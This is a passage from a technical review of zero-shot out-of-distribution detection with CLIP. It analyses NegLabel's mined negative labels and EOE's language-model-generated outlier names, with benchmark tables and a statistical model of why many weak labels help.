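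The ID image's higher score alone doesn't show that grouping helps, because grouping can also raise the scores of OOD images. For example, an OOD image might have the same ID cosines, a cosine of 0.29 with one negative label in each group, and cosines of 0.24 and 0.20 with the other two negative labels. Its score is 0.16 with all four negative labels together and 0.27 with grouping. The gap between the ID and OOD scores grows from about 0.11 to about 0.33. Grouping helps here because the OOD image has a strong match in both groups, while the ID image has one in only one group.

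If an OOD image matched only one negative label, grouping would keep its score high, just as it does for the ID image. In the example of the zebra among horses, dogs and trucks, the single word "zebra" was enough to reject the image. With 100 groups, "zebra" would be in only one. If no other negative label fitted the picture, the other 99 groups would score it as a horse and the average would be around 0.99. NegLabel with grouping therefore needs many words that fit an OOD image moderately well, and gains little from one exact name. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers manually add the names of any outliers they expect, but each name would need to go into every group to have much effect.

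The example pictures suggest that OOD images often match several negative labels. CLIP tends to spread the probability for such an image over these labels, some of which are plainly wrong. A wrong name is still useful if it draws probability away from the ID labels.

On ImageNet-1k, grouping raised AUROC from 93.76% to 94.21% and lowered FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. With randomly chosen words instead of mined ones, it raised AUROC only from 91.95% to 92.01%. Varying the number of groups between 50 and 1,000 made almost no difference. But Adaloglou and colleagues found that grouping lowered AUROC in their tests with a larger CLIP model, and left it out. *A Close Look at Negative Label Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) traces the underlying weakness to the score, which amounts to a worst-case estimate over possible sets of negative labels. This estimate gives great weight to the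 few labels that match best, including any false matches. The paper proposes replacing the exponential weighting with a milder one.

### Mined words against random words

The elaborate selection may be unnecessary if almost any word can take some probability away from the ID labels. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the mined words with random words from WordNet. The table gives averages over the four OOD sets of the ImageNet-1k benchmark, and the results for random words are also averaged over ten draws.

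| Number of labels | Mined AUROC | Mined FPR95 | Random AUROC | Random FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 99.24% | 90.27% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 89.61% | 46.20% | 90.80% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 91.60% | 36.14% | 91.67% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 93.01% | 30.42% | 91.84% | 34.99% |
| 5,000 | 93.93% | 26.63% | 92.01% | 34.67% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 25.40% | 92.01% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 93.85% | 26.56% | 92.09% | 34.23% |
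| 50,000 | 92.70% | 31.67% | 92.16% | 34.03% |

Random words do surprisingly well. In the same paper, 200 of them match MCM's AUROC of 90.82% and improve on its FPR95 of 43.93%. Using 10,000 random words lowers FPR95 to 34.69%, and mining lowers it by about as much again, to 25.40%. Roughly half of NegLabel's improvement over MCM in FPR95 therefore requires no word selection, though part of that half may come from the new score and temperature.

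Mining worsens detection when the list of negative labels is short. The 100 farthest words give an AUROC of 53.16%, close to chance, while 100 random words give 90.27%. Jiang and colleagues explain that the farthest words are far from ID and OOD images alike. A negative label is useful only if OOD images match it better than ID images do, so words that match neither cannot separate them, and all images score close to 1. Jiang and colleagues add that comparing the methods only on short lists is unfair, since mining helps when the lists are longer.

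Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. The standard list of 10,000 mined words is already divided into 100 groups of 100 words, each drawn from across the list instead of from the top. Scoring the images with one randomly chosen group gave an AUROC of 92.20%. Ten groups, or 1,000 words, reached 93.69%, compared with 91.60% for the 1,000 farthest words. A sample from the farthest 10,000 words is therefore better than either the very farthest words or a random draw from all of WordNet.

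The explanation does not account for how suddenly the results change. On iNaturalist, the plant pictures, AUROC rises from 53.18% with the top 100 words to 99.23% with the top 200. Words ranked 101 to 200 can hardly be much closer to plants than those ranked 1 to 100. With so few distant words, many scores may be so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to the same number. Jiang and colleagues do not discuss the jump.

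Performance in the table peaks near 10,000 labels and then declines. NegMining adds the words farthest from the ID labels first, so longer lists include words that are closer to the ID labels and more likely to match ID images. At 50,000 labels, the list covers well over half of the pool, and its AUROC of 92.70% is close to the 92.16% of a random list of the same length. The two scores must converge because both lists contain the same words once they include the whole pool. Jiang and colleagues also present a simple probability model in which more negative labels always help. They attribute the decline to the model's assumptions failing once the added words begin to match ID images.

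The best list size depends on the OOD images. It is 2,000 words for iNaturalist and 10,000 for the other three sets. It also depends on the method. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, which changes how the score uses the negative labels, reports that detection keeps improving as its method samples more words from the corpus.

### Other word lists and other templates

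Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other sources of words. From a list of 370,000 English words tagged by part of speech, they kept the nouns and adjectives, drew 70,000 at random and used NegMining to select 10,000 of those. They did the same with the titles of English and French Wikipedia articles.

| Source of candidates | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 94.21% | 25.40% |
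| Part-of-speech list | 92.84% | 30.59% |
| Wikipedia titles, French | 88.46% | 54.65% |
| Wikipedia titles, English | 88.16% | 47.78% |
| No negative labels (MCM) | 90.82% | 43.93% |

Both sets of Wikipedia titles do worse than MCM, which uses no outlier labels, although Jiang and colleagues describe these results as robust across corpora and even across languages. The English titles fail most clearly on Textures, where the AUROC is 73.38%. This is probably because many Wikipedia articles are about individual people, places and works. NegMining tends to select their titles because they lie far from the ID labels, but they don't describe anything visible in a photograph of cracked paint or woven cloth. WordNet is a good source partly because so many of its nouns name kinds of visible things.

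Adaloglou and colleagues found smaller differences. With 40,000 negative labels, they measured an AUROC of 92.27% for WordNet's nouns and adjectives and 91.78% for the part-of-speech list, which they used without subsampling. Without WordNet's adjectives, the AUROC was almost the same, at 92.31%. These results support the view that ordinary dictionaries work about equally well. The study did not test Wikipedia titles, so it doesn't show that any large collection of phrases would work.

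The template turned out to be just as important. Jiang and colleagues compared eight.

| Template | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| The nice {label}. | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| {label}. | 93.65% | 28.34% |
| A good photo of a {label}. | 92.33% | 32.65% |
| A photo of a {label}. | 91.34% | 36.78% |
| A low resolution photo of a {label}. | 89.89% | 42.73% |
| A blurry photo of a {label}. | 88.68% | 46.64% |
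| A cropped photo of a {label}. | 88.28% | 47.41% |
| A dark photo of a {label}. | 86.50% | 54.00% |

The template changes the embeddings that NegMining ranks, and therefore the words it selects. It also changes the cosines between images and labels afterwards. Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the ranking. Words such as "dark" and "blurry" may make ID labels match OOD pictures better, while "good" and "nice" have the opposite effect. Extra neutral words, such as "photo of a", make all the phrases more alike, so the distances between candidates and ID labels are harder to tell apart.

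The second explanation is more convincing. Words shared by all the phrases pull the embeddings together, and the label with no template came second. The explanation based on positive and negative words fits less well, since "cropped" is hardly negative, yet it did worse than "blurry".

Changing the prompt template from "A photo of a {label}." to "The nice {label}." raises NegLabel's AUROC by 2.87 points. Mining words instead of choosing them at random raises it by 2.20 points. With the ordinary template, NegLabel's AUROC is only half a point above MCM's, although its FPR95 is about seven points lower. Most of the new template's benefit comes from Textures, where FPR95 drops from 72.11% to 43.56%. The comparison with MCM doesn't show how much MCM might gain or lose with the new template.

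### Choosing the settings without outliers

A zero-shot detector has no outliers on which to test its settings, and NegLabel has at least six settings: the word list, the number of labels, the percentile, the temperature, the number of groups and the template. For each, Jiang and colleagues chose the best value in their comparison or one within a few hundredths of a point of the best AUROC. They made all these comparisons on the same four OOD sets they used for the headline result. They say they wrote the two best-performing templates in response to what they had seen with the standard ones.

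Whatever order they made these choices in, the headline figure of 94.21% comes from the benchmark on which the settings look best, so it is probably too optimistic as a forecast for a new task. The percentile and the number of groups matter little, because nearly any value works, and list lengths from 5,000 to 20,000 give results within 0.4 points of one another. The template and the word list matter more, since a plausible but unlucky choice of either lowers the result by about three points or more.

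Tuning on one benchmark is acceptable if the settings then stay fixed for other tasks, as Jiang and colleagues kept them. With the same defaults, NegLabel also beat MCM on tests in which the OOD images came from ImageNet. When 100 ImageNet classes were ID and ImageNet-10 supplied the outliers, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 40.20%, compared with 60.00% for MCM. The defaults also worked with other image-text models, with AUROCs from 90.76% for ALIGN to 94.60% for AltCLIP. Those runs used the same four OOD sets as before, so they show only that the settings carry over to new models.

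The rerun by Adaloglou and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. They used ViT-H, a much larger CLIP model, and six OOD sets chosen for their small overlap with ImageNet's classes. With 10,000 negative labels, NegLabel's average AUROC was 89.30%, about three points below MCM's 92.46%. With 40,000 labels, it rose to 92.27%, still no better than MCM's. Shortening the list generally lowered AUROC in their tests. They conclude that choosing NegLabel's settings requires a validation set of outliers, which a user is unlikely to have.

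Adaloglou and colleagues tested a modified version of NegLabel, with seven templates in place of "The nice {label}.", a temperature ten times smaller than the model's own, and no grouping. They also had a competing method to promote, which uses unlabelled ID images and so falls outside the strict zero-shot setting. Their result does not show that NegLabel as published would fail on the six sets, but it does show that the best list length on one benchmark can be a poor choice on another. It also shows that a different template, temperature or model may be enough to erase the advantage over MCM.

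Someone who has only class names cannot repeat these comparisons, so random words are a safer choice than they first appear. They require no percentile, and the length of the list poses little risk, since AUROC on ImageNet-1k stayed between 91.67% and 92.16% for lists of 1,000 to 50,000 random words. The template remains a guess, and Jiang and colleagues tested random words only with the template that had worked best for mined words.

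## How does EOE get outlier names from a large language model?

EOE, short for "envisioning outlier exposure", gets outlier names from a large language model, whereas NegLabel finds distant words by comparing embeddings. Cao, Zhong and colleagues introduced EOE in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The user gives the language model the ID labels and asks for other classes that look similar. CLIP then compares every image with the ID labels and the suggested names together.

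The language model receives no images and generates the outlier names before the detector processes any, so EOE is strictly zero-shot. Like NegLabel, EOE uses one list of outlier labels for all images, but its list is much shorter. Cao and colleagues use 500 names for far and fine-grained OOD detection and three names per ID class for near OOD detection. They generated each list three times with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and averaged the results.

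### Three prompts

Cao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each kind of OOD detection. The table shows what they requested in each prompt and some of the names GPT-3.5 returned.

| Kind of OOD | Request | ID labels | Some of the names returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Summarise the ID classes into broad categories, then list classes that look like those categories but are unrelated to them | The dishes in Food-101 | orchid, watermelon, sunflower, neon graffiti |
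| Near | List classes that look like this one but come from different domains | horse | zebra, giraffe, deer |
| Fine-grained | List members of the same category that are missing from the ID labels | 50 of the dishes in Food-101 | durian, affogato, pizza |

The far prompt starts with broad categories so that one request can cover a long list of classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet-1k. The near prompt handles one ID label at a time. For the fine-grained prompt, the user must also name the shared category, such as "bird" or "food".

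Two of these replies contain names of actual OOD classes. "Zebra" is a class in ImageNet-20, which supplies the OOD images when ImageNet-10 is ID. GPT-3.5 suggested it even though the prompt asked for classes from different domains and zebras are closely related to horses, which are an ImageNet-10 class. "Pizza" is one of the Food-101 dishes held back as OOD. Such matches may be less common with a private list of classes, because GPT-3.5's training text probably included the class names of these well-known datasets.

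Each prompt also contains a worked example. In the far prompt, the ID classes are husky dog, Garfield cat, churches and truck, and the outliers are black stone, mountain, ginkgo tree, river and rapeseed. Cao and colleagues note that their examples contain no ID classes from the tests. However, four of these five outliers are plants or landscapes, and most of the OOD images in the ImageNet-1k benchmark show plants, nature scenes or other places. The example may have led the model to suggest the kinds of outliers that the benchmark contains.

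The names for ImageNet-1k fit this suspicion. Cao and colleagues print the 300 names from one of their experiments. The list begins with "sunflower", "waterfall" and "desert", and nearly all of it is scenery, flowers and weather. "Colorful hot air balloons" appears several times, and long stretches towards the end repeat earlier ones word for word.

### Names that overlap with the ID labels

A language model prompted for similar classes may return some of the ID classes themselves. Cao and colleagues remove these by string matching, which leaves synonyms and subtypes in place. For example, ImageNet-1k has a class called "balloon", so a picture of a hot air balloon is an ID image, but it is very likely to falsely match the outlier label "colorful hot air balloons". The outlier list also includes "sandy beach paradise", although ImageNet has a class for beaches.

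When ImageNet-20 was the ID list, Cao and colleagues added a second filter that removed every suggested name whose cosine similarity to an ID label was above 0.85, because otherwise the detector would have rejected too many ID images. They mention this cut-off for only one test and do not report the result without it. Like the filter by meaning in the ZOC rerun, a strict cut-off could remove useful names, such as "zebra" when "horse" is an ID label.

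### The score

EOE applies a softmax to the ID and outlier labels together. It takes the highest probability among the ID labels and subtracts a penalty for the highest probability among the outlier labels. With pᵢ for the probability of ID label i and qⱼ for that of outlier label j:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ − β · maxⱼ qⱼ

The number β sets the size of the penalty. Cao and colleagues use 0.25 for their main results.

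The printed formula has no temperature, which amounts to τ = 1, MCM's default. The paper's results support this reading. With τ = 1 and N labels in total, the approximation that explained MCM's ranking gives

S(x) ≈ (1/N) · [(1 − β) + s_ID − β·s_out − (1 − β)·s̄]

where s_ID is the image's highest cosine with an ID label, s_out is its highest cosine with an outlier label, and s̄ is its average cosine over all N labels. If β is 1, the average drops out and images rank by s_ID − s_out. Cao and colleagues also tested this plain difference as a score of its own. On ImageNet-1k against Textures, it had an FPR95 of 75.65%, and EOE with β = 1 had 75.04%. In the fine-grained food test, the figures were 44.90% and 45.39%. The two scores would probably have differed much more with a temperature of 0.01.

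The approximation also shows why EOE needs a penalty. With β = 0, the outlier labels affect the ranking only through the average. Suppose 500 outlier labels join the 1,000 labels of ImageNet-1k, and one of them fits an image well enough to raise its cosine by 0.1. The average rises by less than 0.0001, so even a label that fits this well has almost no effect. NegLabel's temperature of 0.01 allows one strong match to outweigh the ID labels, whereas EOE keeps the higher temperature and subtracts the strongest match separately.

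Cao and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, which gives the lowest possible score to any image that matches an outlier label better than every ID label. Its FPR95 was 100% in the food test and on NINCO, a set of near OOD images for ImageNet-1k. This happens when more than 5% of the ID images match an outlier label best. Those images all get the lowest score, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must accept every image.

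### What the names and the penalty contribute

The ImageNet-1k experiments with different values of β show how much of EOE's gain comes from adding names and how much from the penalty. The table gives FPR95 with 500 names, except in the last column.

| Setting | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no outlier names | 30.92% | 37.59% | 44.71% | 57.85% | 42.77% | 90.77% |
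| Names, β = 0 | 24.34% | 31.04% | 38.92% | 55.87% | 37.54% | 91.72% |
| Names, β = 0.25 | 12.29% | 20.40% | 30.16% | 57.53% | 30.09% | 92.96% |
| Names, β = 0.5 | 8.20% | 16.96% | 26.69% | 62.23% | 28.52% | 93.06% |
| Names, β = 1 | 7.47% | 17.92% | 28.04% | 75.04% | 32.12% | 91.66% |

Adding the names without a penalty lowers the average FPR95 by 5.23 points, and the default penalty lowers it by another 7.45. The penalty therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, but it helps only if the names fit the OOD images.

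EOE improves most on the kinds of images that its names describe. With the default penalty, FPR95 falls by more than half on the plants of iNaturalist and by nearly half on the nature scenes of SUN. On Textures, FPR95 hardly changes, and a larger penalty makes it much worse. Few names in a list of sunsets and waterfalls fit a close-up of cracked paint, so the penalty lowers the scores of ID images about as much as those of texture images, or more.

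The variety of the names matters more than their number. With β = 0.25, FPR95 fell only from 33.36% with 100 names to 32.94% with 300, probably because so many of the extra names were repeats. It fell to 30.09% with 500 names, mainly because of a large improvement on iNaturalist.

### When the penalty is too large

In near OOD detection, the outlier labels resemble the ID classes by design, so ID images match them fairly well too. A large penalty therefore makes detection much worse. The next table gives FPR95 with three outlier labels per ID class. The OOD images come from ImageNet-20 in the first results column and from ImageNet-10 in the second.

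| Setting | ImageNet-10 as ID | ImageNet-20 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, no outlier names | 5.00% | 17.40% |
| β = 0 | 6.50% | 16.40% |
| β = 0.25 | 4.20% | 13.93% |
| β = 0.5 | 4.00% | 15.47% |
| β = 0.75 | 11.10% | 22.13% |
| β = 1 | 32.60% | 30.00% |

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a picture of a horse, an ID class, has a cosine of 0.29 with "horse", 0.27 with the outlier label "deer", and 0.18 on average across labels. A picture of a hot air balloon, which is OOD here, has a cosine of 0.22 with its best ID label, 0.19 with its best outlier label, and 0.17 on average. With β = 0.25, the part of the score that varies between images is 0.088 for the horse and 0.045 for the balloon, so the horse correctly scores higher. With β = 1, it is 0.02 for the horse and 0.03 for the balloon, so the horse scores lower. This happens because the full penalty cancels out the average,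 so how far "horse" is above the average label no longer affects the score.

A large penalty helped in the fine-grained test on pet breeds, where FPR95 with 500 names fell steadily from 59.90% with β = 0 to 36.57% with β = 1. Cao and colleagues recommend a β between 0.25 and 0.5, which is a reasonable compromise for someone who has no OOD images to test. They used 0.25 in their main results, although 0.5 would have given a better figure on ImageNet-1k.

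EOE seems less sensitive than NegLabel to the choice of template. Its FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 30.09% with "A photo of a {label}." alone and 29.14% when the text embeddings from five templates were averaged.

### The wording of the prompt and the choice of language model

Cao and colleagues tested whether asking for similar classes matters. They tried one prompt asking for visually dissimilar classes and another, which they call "irrelevant", asking for unrelated classes without mentioning appearance. They also replaced GPT-3.5 with other language models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows averages over three tests: ImageNet-1k against Textures, ImageNet-1k against NINCO, and one half of Food-101 against the other.

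| Source of names | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 60.21% | 84.04% |
| GPT-3.5, irrelevant classes | 60.64% | 83.39% |
| GPT-3.5, dissimilar classes | 57.98% | 84.58% |
| GPT-3.5, similar classes | 56.37% | 84.85% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, similar classes | 55.09% | 85.00% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, similar classes | 54.71% | 84.93% |
| Gemini Pro, similar classes | 54.39% | 85.19% |
| GPT-4, similar classes | 54.24% | 85.04% |

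Asking for similar classes works best, but asking for dissimilar ones achieves more than half of that reduction in FPR95. The prompts alone don't easily explain why "dissimilar" and "irrelevant" give different results. For a horse, GPT-3.5 returned pineapple, laptop and mountain as dissimilar classes, and pineapple, laptop and sunglasses as irrelevant ones. All three prompts also included the same worked example, which gives trumpets, helmets and rucksacks as the answers for a water jug, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

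The choice of language model had a modest effect. GPT-3.5, which produced the paper's main results, had the highest (worst) FPR95 of the five models, and GPT-4 lowered it by 2.13 points. On NINCO, however, GPT-4's AUROC was about two points lower than GPT-3.5's.

Claude 2 and LLaMA2-7B had a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5 with the short ImageNet-10 list, but Cao and colleagues could not use them for the larger comparison. Claude 2 refused to process lists as long as ImageNet-1k's, and LLaMA2-7B did not reliably produce the required output format. Both models date from 2023, and these limitations may not apply to current models.

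### When the language model does not know the ID classes

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that EOE works only if the language model can interpret the ID labels. It may fail if the classes are highly specialised or too new to appear in the training data. They suggest first using a prompt to check whether the model has information about the classes, and using MCM if it does not. Alternatively, the user can describe the classes' appearance in the prompt. They do not report testing either suggestion.

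An earlier experiment gives some idea how well a language model can judge its own knowledge. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023) used a GPT-3 model to describe the ID classes, not to name outliers. For each class, they asked the model which visual features distinguish it in a photograph. They turned each answer into a phrase such as "goldfish which has long, flowing tail" and compared images with these phrases instead of the bare class name.

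The descriptions improved CLIP's classification but usually worsened its OOD detection. On ImageNet-1k, accuracy rose from 64.05% to 68.03%, while the average FPR95 rose from 42.74% to 48.99%. FPR95 also rose on cars, food and pets, and fell only on birds. Dai and colleagues blame false descriptions, such as a hen with a "featherless head" and "webbed red-orange legs". They also found that descriptions increased the similarity between OOD images and the ID classes. Even a correct description, such as small, black eyes for a goldfish, can do this because it also fits many other things.

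To filter out unreliable descriptions, Dai and colleagues generated several sets of descriptions for each class and used CLIP to find the 50 best-matching images for each set among 50,000 unlabelled ones. If most of the sets retrieved nearly the same images, they used the descriptions; otherwise they used only the class name. FPR95 was 40.45% with this filter, and fell to 37.71% when they also compared the descriptions with the names of objects that a separate detector found in the picture.

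They also asked the language model to rate its own descriptions. This reduced FPR95 from 47.87% without any filter to 40.83%, but the image-based filter reduced it further, to 37.71%. Cao and colleagues' suggestion may also work because the model's own judgement is useful, although judging a description is a different task from judging whether a class is familiar. The image-based filter would not fit a strict zero-shot detector, because the 50,000 images came from ImageNet's training set.

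Later work continued to use descriptions of the ID classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) asks a language model almost the same question and adds the answers to the usual template. It reports that the longer prompts work better than class names alone. Language models can also describe the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Synthetic Outlier Generation* (Yoon, 2024) summarises a method that generates outliers at three levels of detail: single words, descriptions and full captions.

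### When the user does not know what kind of OOD to expect

The second limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge is that the user must know whether the OOD images will be far, near or fine-grained to choose the right one of three prompts. They call this a minor restriction, but a detector may encounter all three kinds. For example, a bird classifier could receive photographs of other birds, bats and empty gardens on the same day.

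They therefore repeated the near and fine-grained tests with the far prompt. The table gives FPR95.

| ID classes | MCM | Prompt for the task | Far prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 (near) | 5.00% | 4.20% | 5.47% |
| ImageNet-20 (near) | 17.40% | 13.93% | 11.40% |
| Birds (fine-grained) | 83.58% | 74.74% | 77.84% |
| Cars (fine-grained) | 83.99% | 76.83% | 76.24% |
| Food (fine-grained) | 43.38% | 37.95% | 39.98% |
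| Pets (fine-grained) | 63.92% | 52.55% | 67.27% |

With the far prompt, EOE has a lower FPR95 than MCM in four of the six tests. In two of them, it does better than with the prompt written for the task. The main exception is pets, where FPR95 is nearly 15 points higher than with the fine-grained prompt. A user who cannot predict the OOD images could use the far prompt and still expect some benefit in most cases.

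EOE could also combine its prompts when the task is unknown. *Vision Also You Need*, the paper that introduced MM-OOD, suggests mixing names for near and far OOD in equal parts in that case. A mixed list would cover more kinds of outliers, but the names for near OOD would still cause false matches, so the penalty would need to stay small.

### Weaker and newer language models

EOE did much worse when Xu, Liu and colleagues reran it as a baseline in *Vision Also You Need*, although the comparison by Cao and colleagues suggests that almost any language model will do. Xu, Liu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts images as well as text, instead of GPT-3.5. On ImageNet-1k, EOE's average FPR95 was between 58.27% and 60.40%, depending on the number of broad categories that summarised the ID classes. MCM's was 42.77% in the original paper, so using these names appears to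 have been worse than using none.

MM-OOD itself did only slightly better in the same experiment, with an FPR95 between 57.34% and 59.59%. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that their method works at the scale of ImageNet-1k, but leave MCM out of the comparison. Part of the gap may come from the two papers' different setups. With bird species as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, for example, MCM has an FPR95 of 9.83% in one paper and 31.48% in the other.

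A newer model did not necessarily provide better names. With Food-101 as ID and 20 broad categories, EOE had an average FPR95 of 2.22% with LLaVA-1.5 and 4.22% with the more recent Qwen2-VL, compared with 2.95% for MCM. Another model, InternVL2.5, sometimes replied that it could not understand the image, although EOE's prompts contain no image.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether far OOD detection needs a language model. With bird species as ID, they replaced MM-OOD's generated names with random words from WordNet. The average FPR95 was 4.30% with the random words, 3.90% with the generated names and 13.91% with MCM, so the random words achieved nearly all of the improvement over MCM. This was an easy test because birds look very different from most plants, scenes and textures. It therefore provides little evidence about near or fine-grained OOD detection, where knowing which classes resemble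 one another should help most.

None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. *Vision Also You Need* appeared in January 2026 but tested models that were already more than a year old. Current models would probably avoid some of the obvious faults in GPT-3.5's list, such as repeated phrases and names that overlap with ImageNet classes. They may also be able to name more of the species and products that a specialised classifier has to distinguish.

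A better language model would still have only the ID labels to work from. On Textures, EOE's FPR95 was 57.53% with GPT-3.5 and 53.65% with GPT-4, compared with 24.29% when CLIP was given the true outlier names. Most of that gap remains with GPT-4 because a list of animals and objects doesn't suggest that the OOD images will show cracked paint or woven cloth. The user could ask for names of surfaces and patterns, but would first have to think of them as possible outliers.

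## Why do outlier names help when they do not match the image?

Esmaeilpour and colleagues illustrate ZOC with a picture of a boat. The ID labels are "airplane", "automobile", "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog", and the decoder never produces the word "boat". Taken together, the words it does produce still fit the picture better than the six ID labels, so ZOC correctly rejects the picture.

Cao and colleagues describe a similar case for EOE. With ImageNet-10 as the ID list, GPT-3.5 suggested "submarine" as an outlier label. Pictures of steam locomotives, one of the OOD classes, were more similar to "submarine" than to any other label, ID or outlier. Likewise, with ImageNet-20 as the ID list, pictures of antelopes were most similar to "giraffe". Cao and colleagues argue that a language model will rarely guess the true class names, because nobody can predict what a detector will encounter, but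 that it doesn't need to guess them.

"Submarine" is the wrong name for a locomotive, but it can still help if it matches the image better than the ID labels do and matches ID images poorly. The second requirement could be a problem with ImageNet-10, which imitates the classes of CIFAR-10. Those classes include ships, and a picture of a ship might match "submarine" too. Jiang and colleagues state the general condition that a label can help if ID images match it less well than OOD images do, so the label doesn't have to be true of any image.

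A name close to the right one is more likely to meet this condition. *NegAS* (2026), a method for finding unfamiliar objects within larger scenes, provides some evidence. It measures how similar each true OOD class name is to the closest negative label. On OpenImages, where the labels didn't cover some OOD classes well, adding random noise to the label embeddings helped because it spreads each label over neighbouring meanings. The noise helped little on MS-COCO, where the labels already covered the OOD classes well.

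### Adding up weak evidence

A single label that barely meets the condition is almost useless, but thousands of them together could be very effective. Jiang and colleagues show this with a simplified detector that ignores the ID labels. It counts an image as matching a negative label if their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, and it rejects images that match too many.

Suppose an ID image matches any given negative label with probability p₁ and an OOD image does so with probability p₂, where p₁ is smaller than p₂. If the matches are independent, the number of matches among M labels follows a binomial distribution, with mean Mp and standard deviation √(Mp(1−p)). For large M, this is close to a normal distribution. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must set its threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the ID mean. The share of OOD images below that threshold is then

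FPR95 = Φ( [1.645·√(p₁(1−p₁)) − √M·(p₂−p₁)] / √(p₂(1−p₂)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

Take match rates of 1.0% for ID images and 1.5% for OOD images.

| Independent labels | Matches, ID image | Matches, OOD image | Threshold | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 ± 3.1 | 15 ± 3.8 | 15.2 | about 52% |
| 5,000 | 50 ± 7.0 | 75 ± 8.6 | 61.6 | about 6% |
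| 10,000 | 100 ± 9.9 | 150 ± 12.2 | 116.4 | about 0.3% |

The gap between the two means grows in proportion to M, while the standard deviations grow only with √M. The two distributions overlap heavily with 1,000 labels but barely overlap with 10,000. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, FPR95 always falls as M increases. A larger difference between p₂ and p₁ also lowers FPR95, and they use this to justify favoring words far from the ID labels in NegMining.

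### The model against the measurements

Jiang and colleagues also ran the simplified detector on ImageNet-1k, with 10,000 mined labels and a matching threshold of 0.25. It averaged an AUROC of 78.12% and an FPR95 of 60.97%. They take this as support for the theory, and it does show that OOD images tend to match more of the negative labels. But the separation is much weaker than the model predicts for so many independent labels. It was good only on the plants of iNaturalist, where FPR95 was 3.47%. On Places, FPR95 was 89.44%, not much better than guessing.

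The fixed threshold is part of the problem, because CLIP's cosine similarities shift from image to image. Jiang and colleagues partly corrected for this by scoring each image by the share of its matches that were ID labels, which lowered FPR95 to 40.53%. NegLabel's actual score goes further by using a temperature of 0.01, which gives much weight only to labels close to the image's best match. The score therefore works rather like a count whose threshold adjusts to each image.

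Even with the real score, the number of labels matters much less than in the model. A tenfold increase in mined labels, from 1,000 to 10,000, lowered FPR95 from 36.14% to 25.40%. With the match rates in the table, the model predicts the same drop from about 40% more independent labels.

Most of that drop came from the choice of words rather than their number, because the 1,000 farthest words are a poor selection. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 words from across the list of 10,000, FPR95 was already 27.48%, and using the full list lowered it by only two more points. With random words from WordNet, going from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by one point. In both comparisons, the added words were on average as good as the earlier ones, so lower quality cannot explain why they helped so little.

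The more likely explanation is that the labels are not independent. A picture that matches "sea" will probably match "ocean", "coast" and "wave" as well, so the last three words add little new evidence. If the matches of any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then M labels are worth only

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.001, 1,000 labels are worth 500 independent ones and 10,000 are worth about 910. At the match rates in the table, and keeping the normal approximation, FPR95 would then fall from about 67% to 54%, and no list of any length could bring it below 52%.

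The binomial model assumes that all ID images share one match rate and all OOD images share another. In practice, a cluttered image of an ID object may match more of the negative labels than a plain image of an OOD object. A longer list measures each image's match rate more precisely, but it can't change which of the two has the higher rate.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses, noting that new labels may overlap in meaning with earlier ones or separate ID from OOD images less well. In an appendix, they extend the proof to labels with different match rates, using a version of the central limit theorem that doesn't require identical distributions. The extension still requires independence, the assumption that the measurements contradict most clearly.

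Declining label quality helps explain why NegLabel gets worse beyond 10,000 labels. This can happen even while each added label still meets the condition for a useful name, which is that it matches OOD images more often than ID images. Suppose 10,000 labels each match ID images at a rate of 1.0% and OOD images at 1.5%, and another 10,000 have rates of 1.0% and 1.1%. Adding the second set raises FPR95 from 0.3% to about 1.1%, because the new labels add nearly as much random variation as the old ones but only a fifth as much signal. A detector that counts all matches equally should therefore leave out the weakest labels, even if they meet the condition.

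Adding more names from a current language model can also stop helping. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose OOD images come from the ImageNet-1k validation set, and uses GPT-5.4 to generate names of sibling classes for each ID class. The names enter the list in random order, so later ones are no worse on average. On NINCO, FPR95 fell steadily from 49.9% with five names per class to 40.6% with 60. On the new benchmark, it levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 names, then rose to 60.9% with all of them. That rise is only slightly larger than the variation of 1.0 to 1.5 points between runs with 20 names per class. The number of useful names therefore depends on the OOD images as well as on how much the names overlap.

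### What the true names achieve

If approximate names help, exact ones should help more. Fort and colleagues tested this before methods for finding names existed, with applications in mind where the user knows which outliers to expect but has no images of them. They gave CLIP the true OOD class names along with the ID labels and scored each image by the total probability CLIP assigned to the ID labels.

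| ID classes | OOD images | Outlier labels | AUROC without them | AUROC with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 class names | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 class names | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

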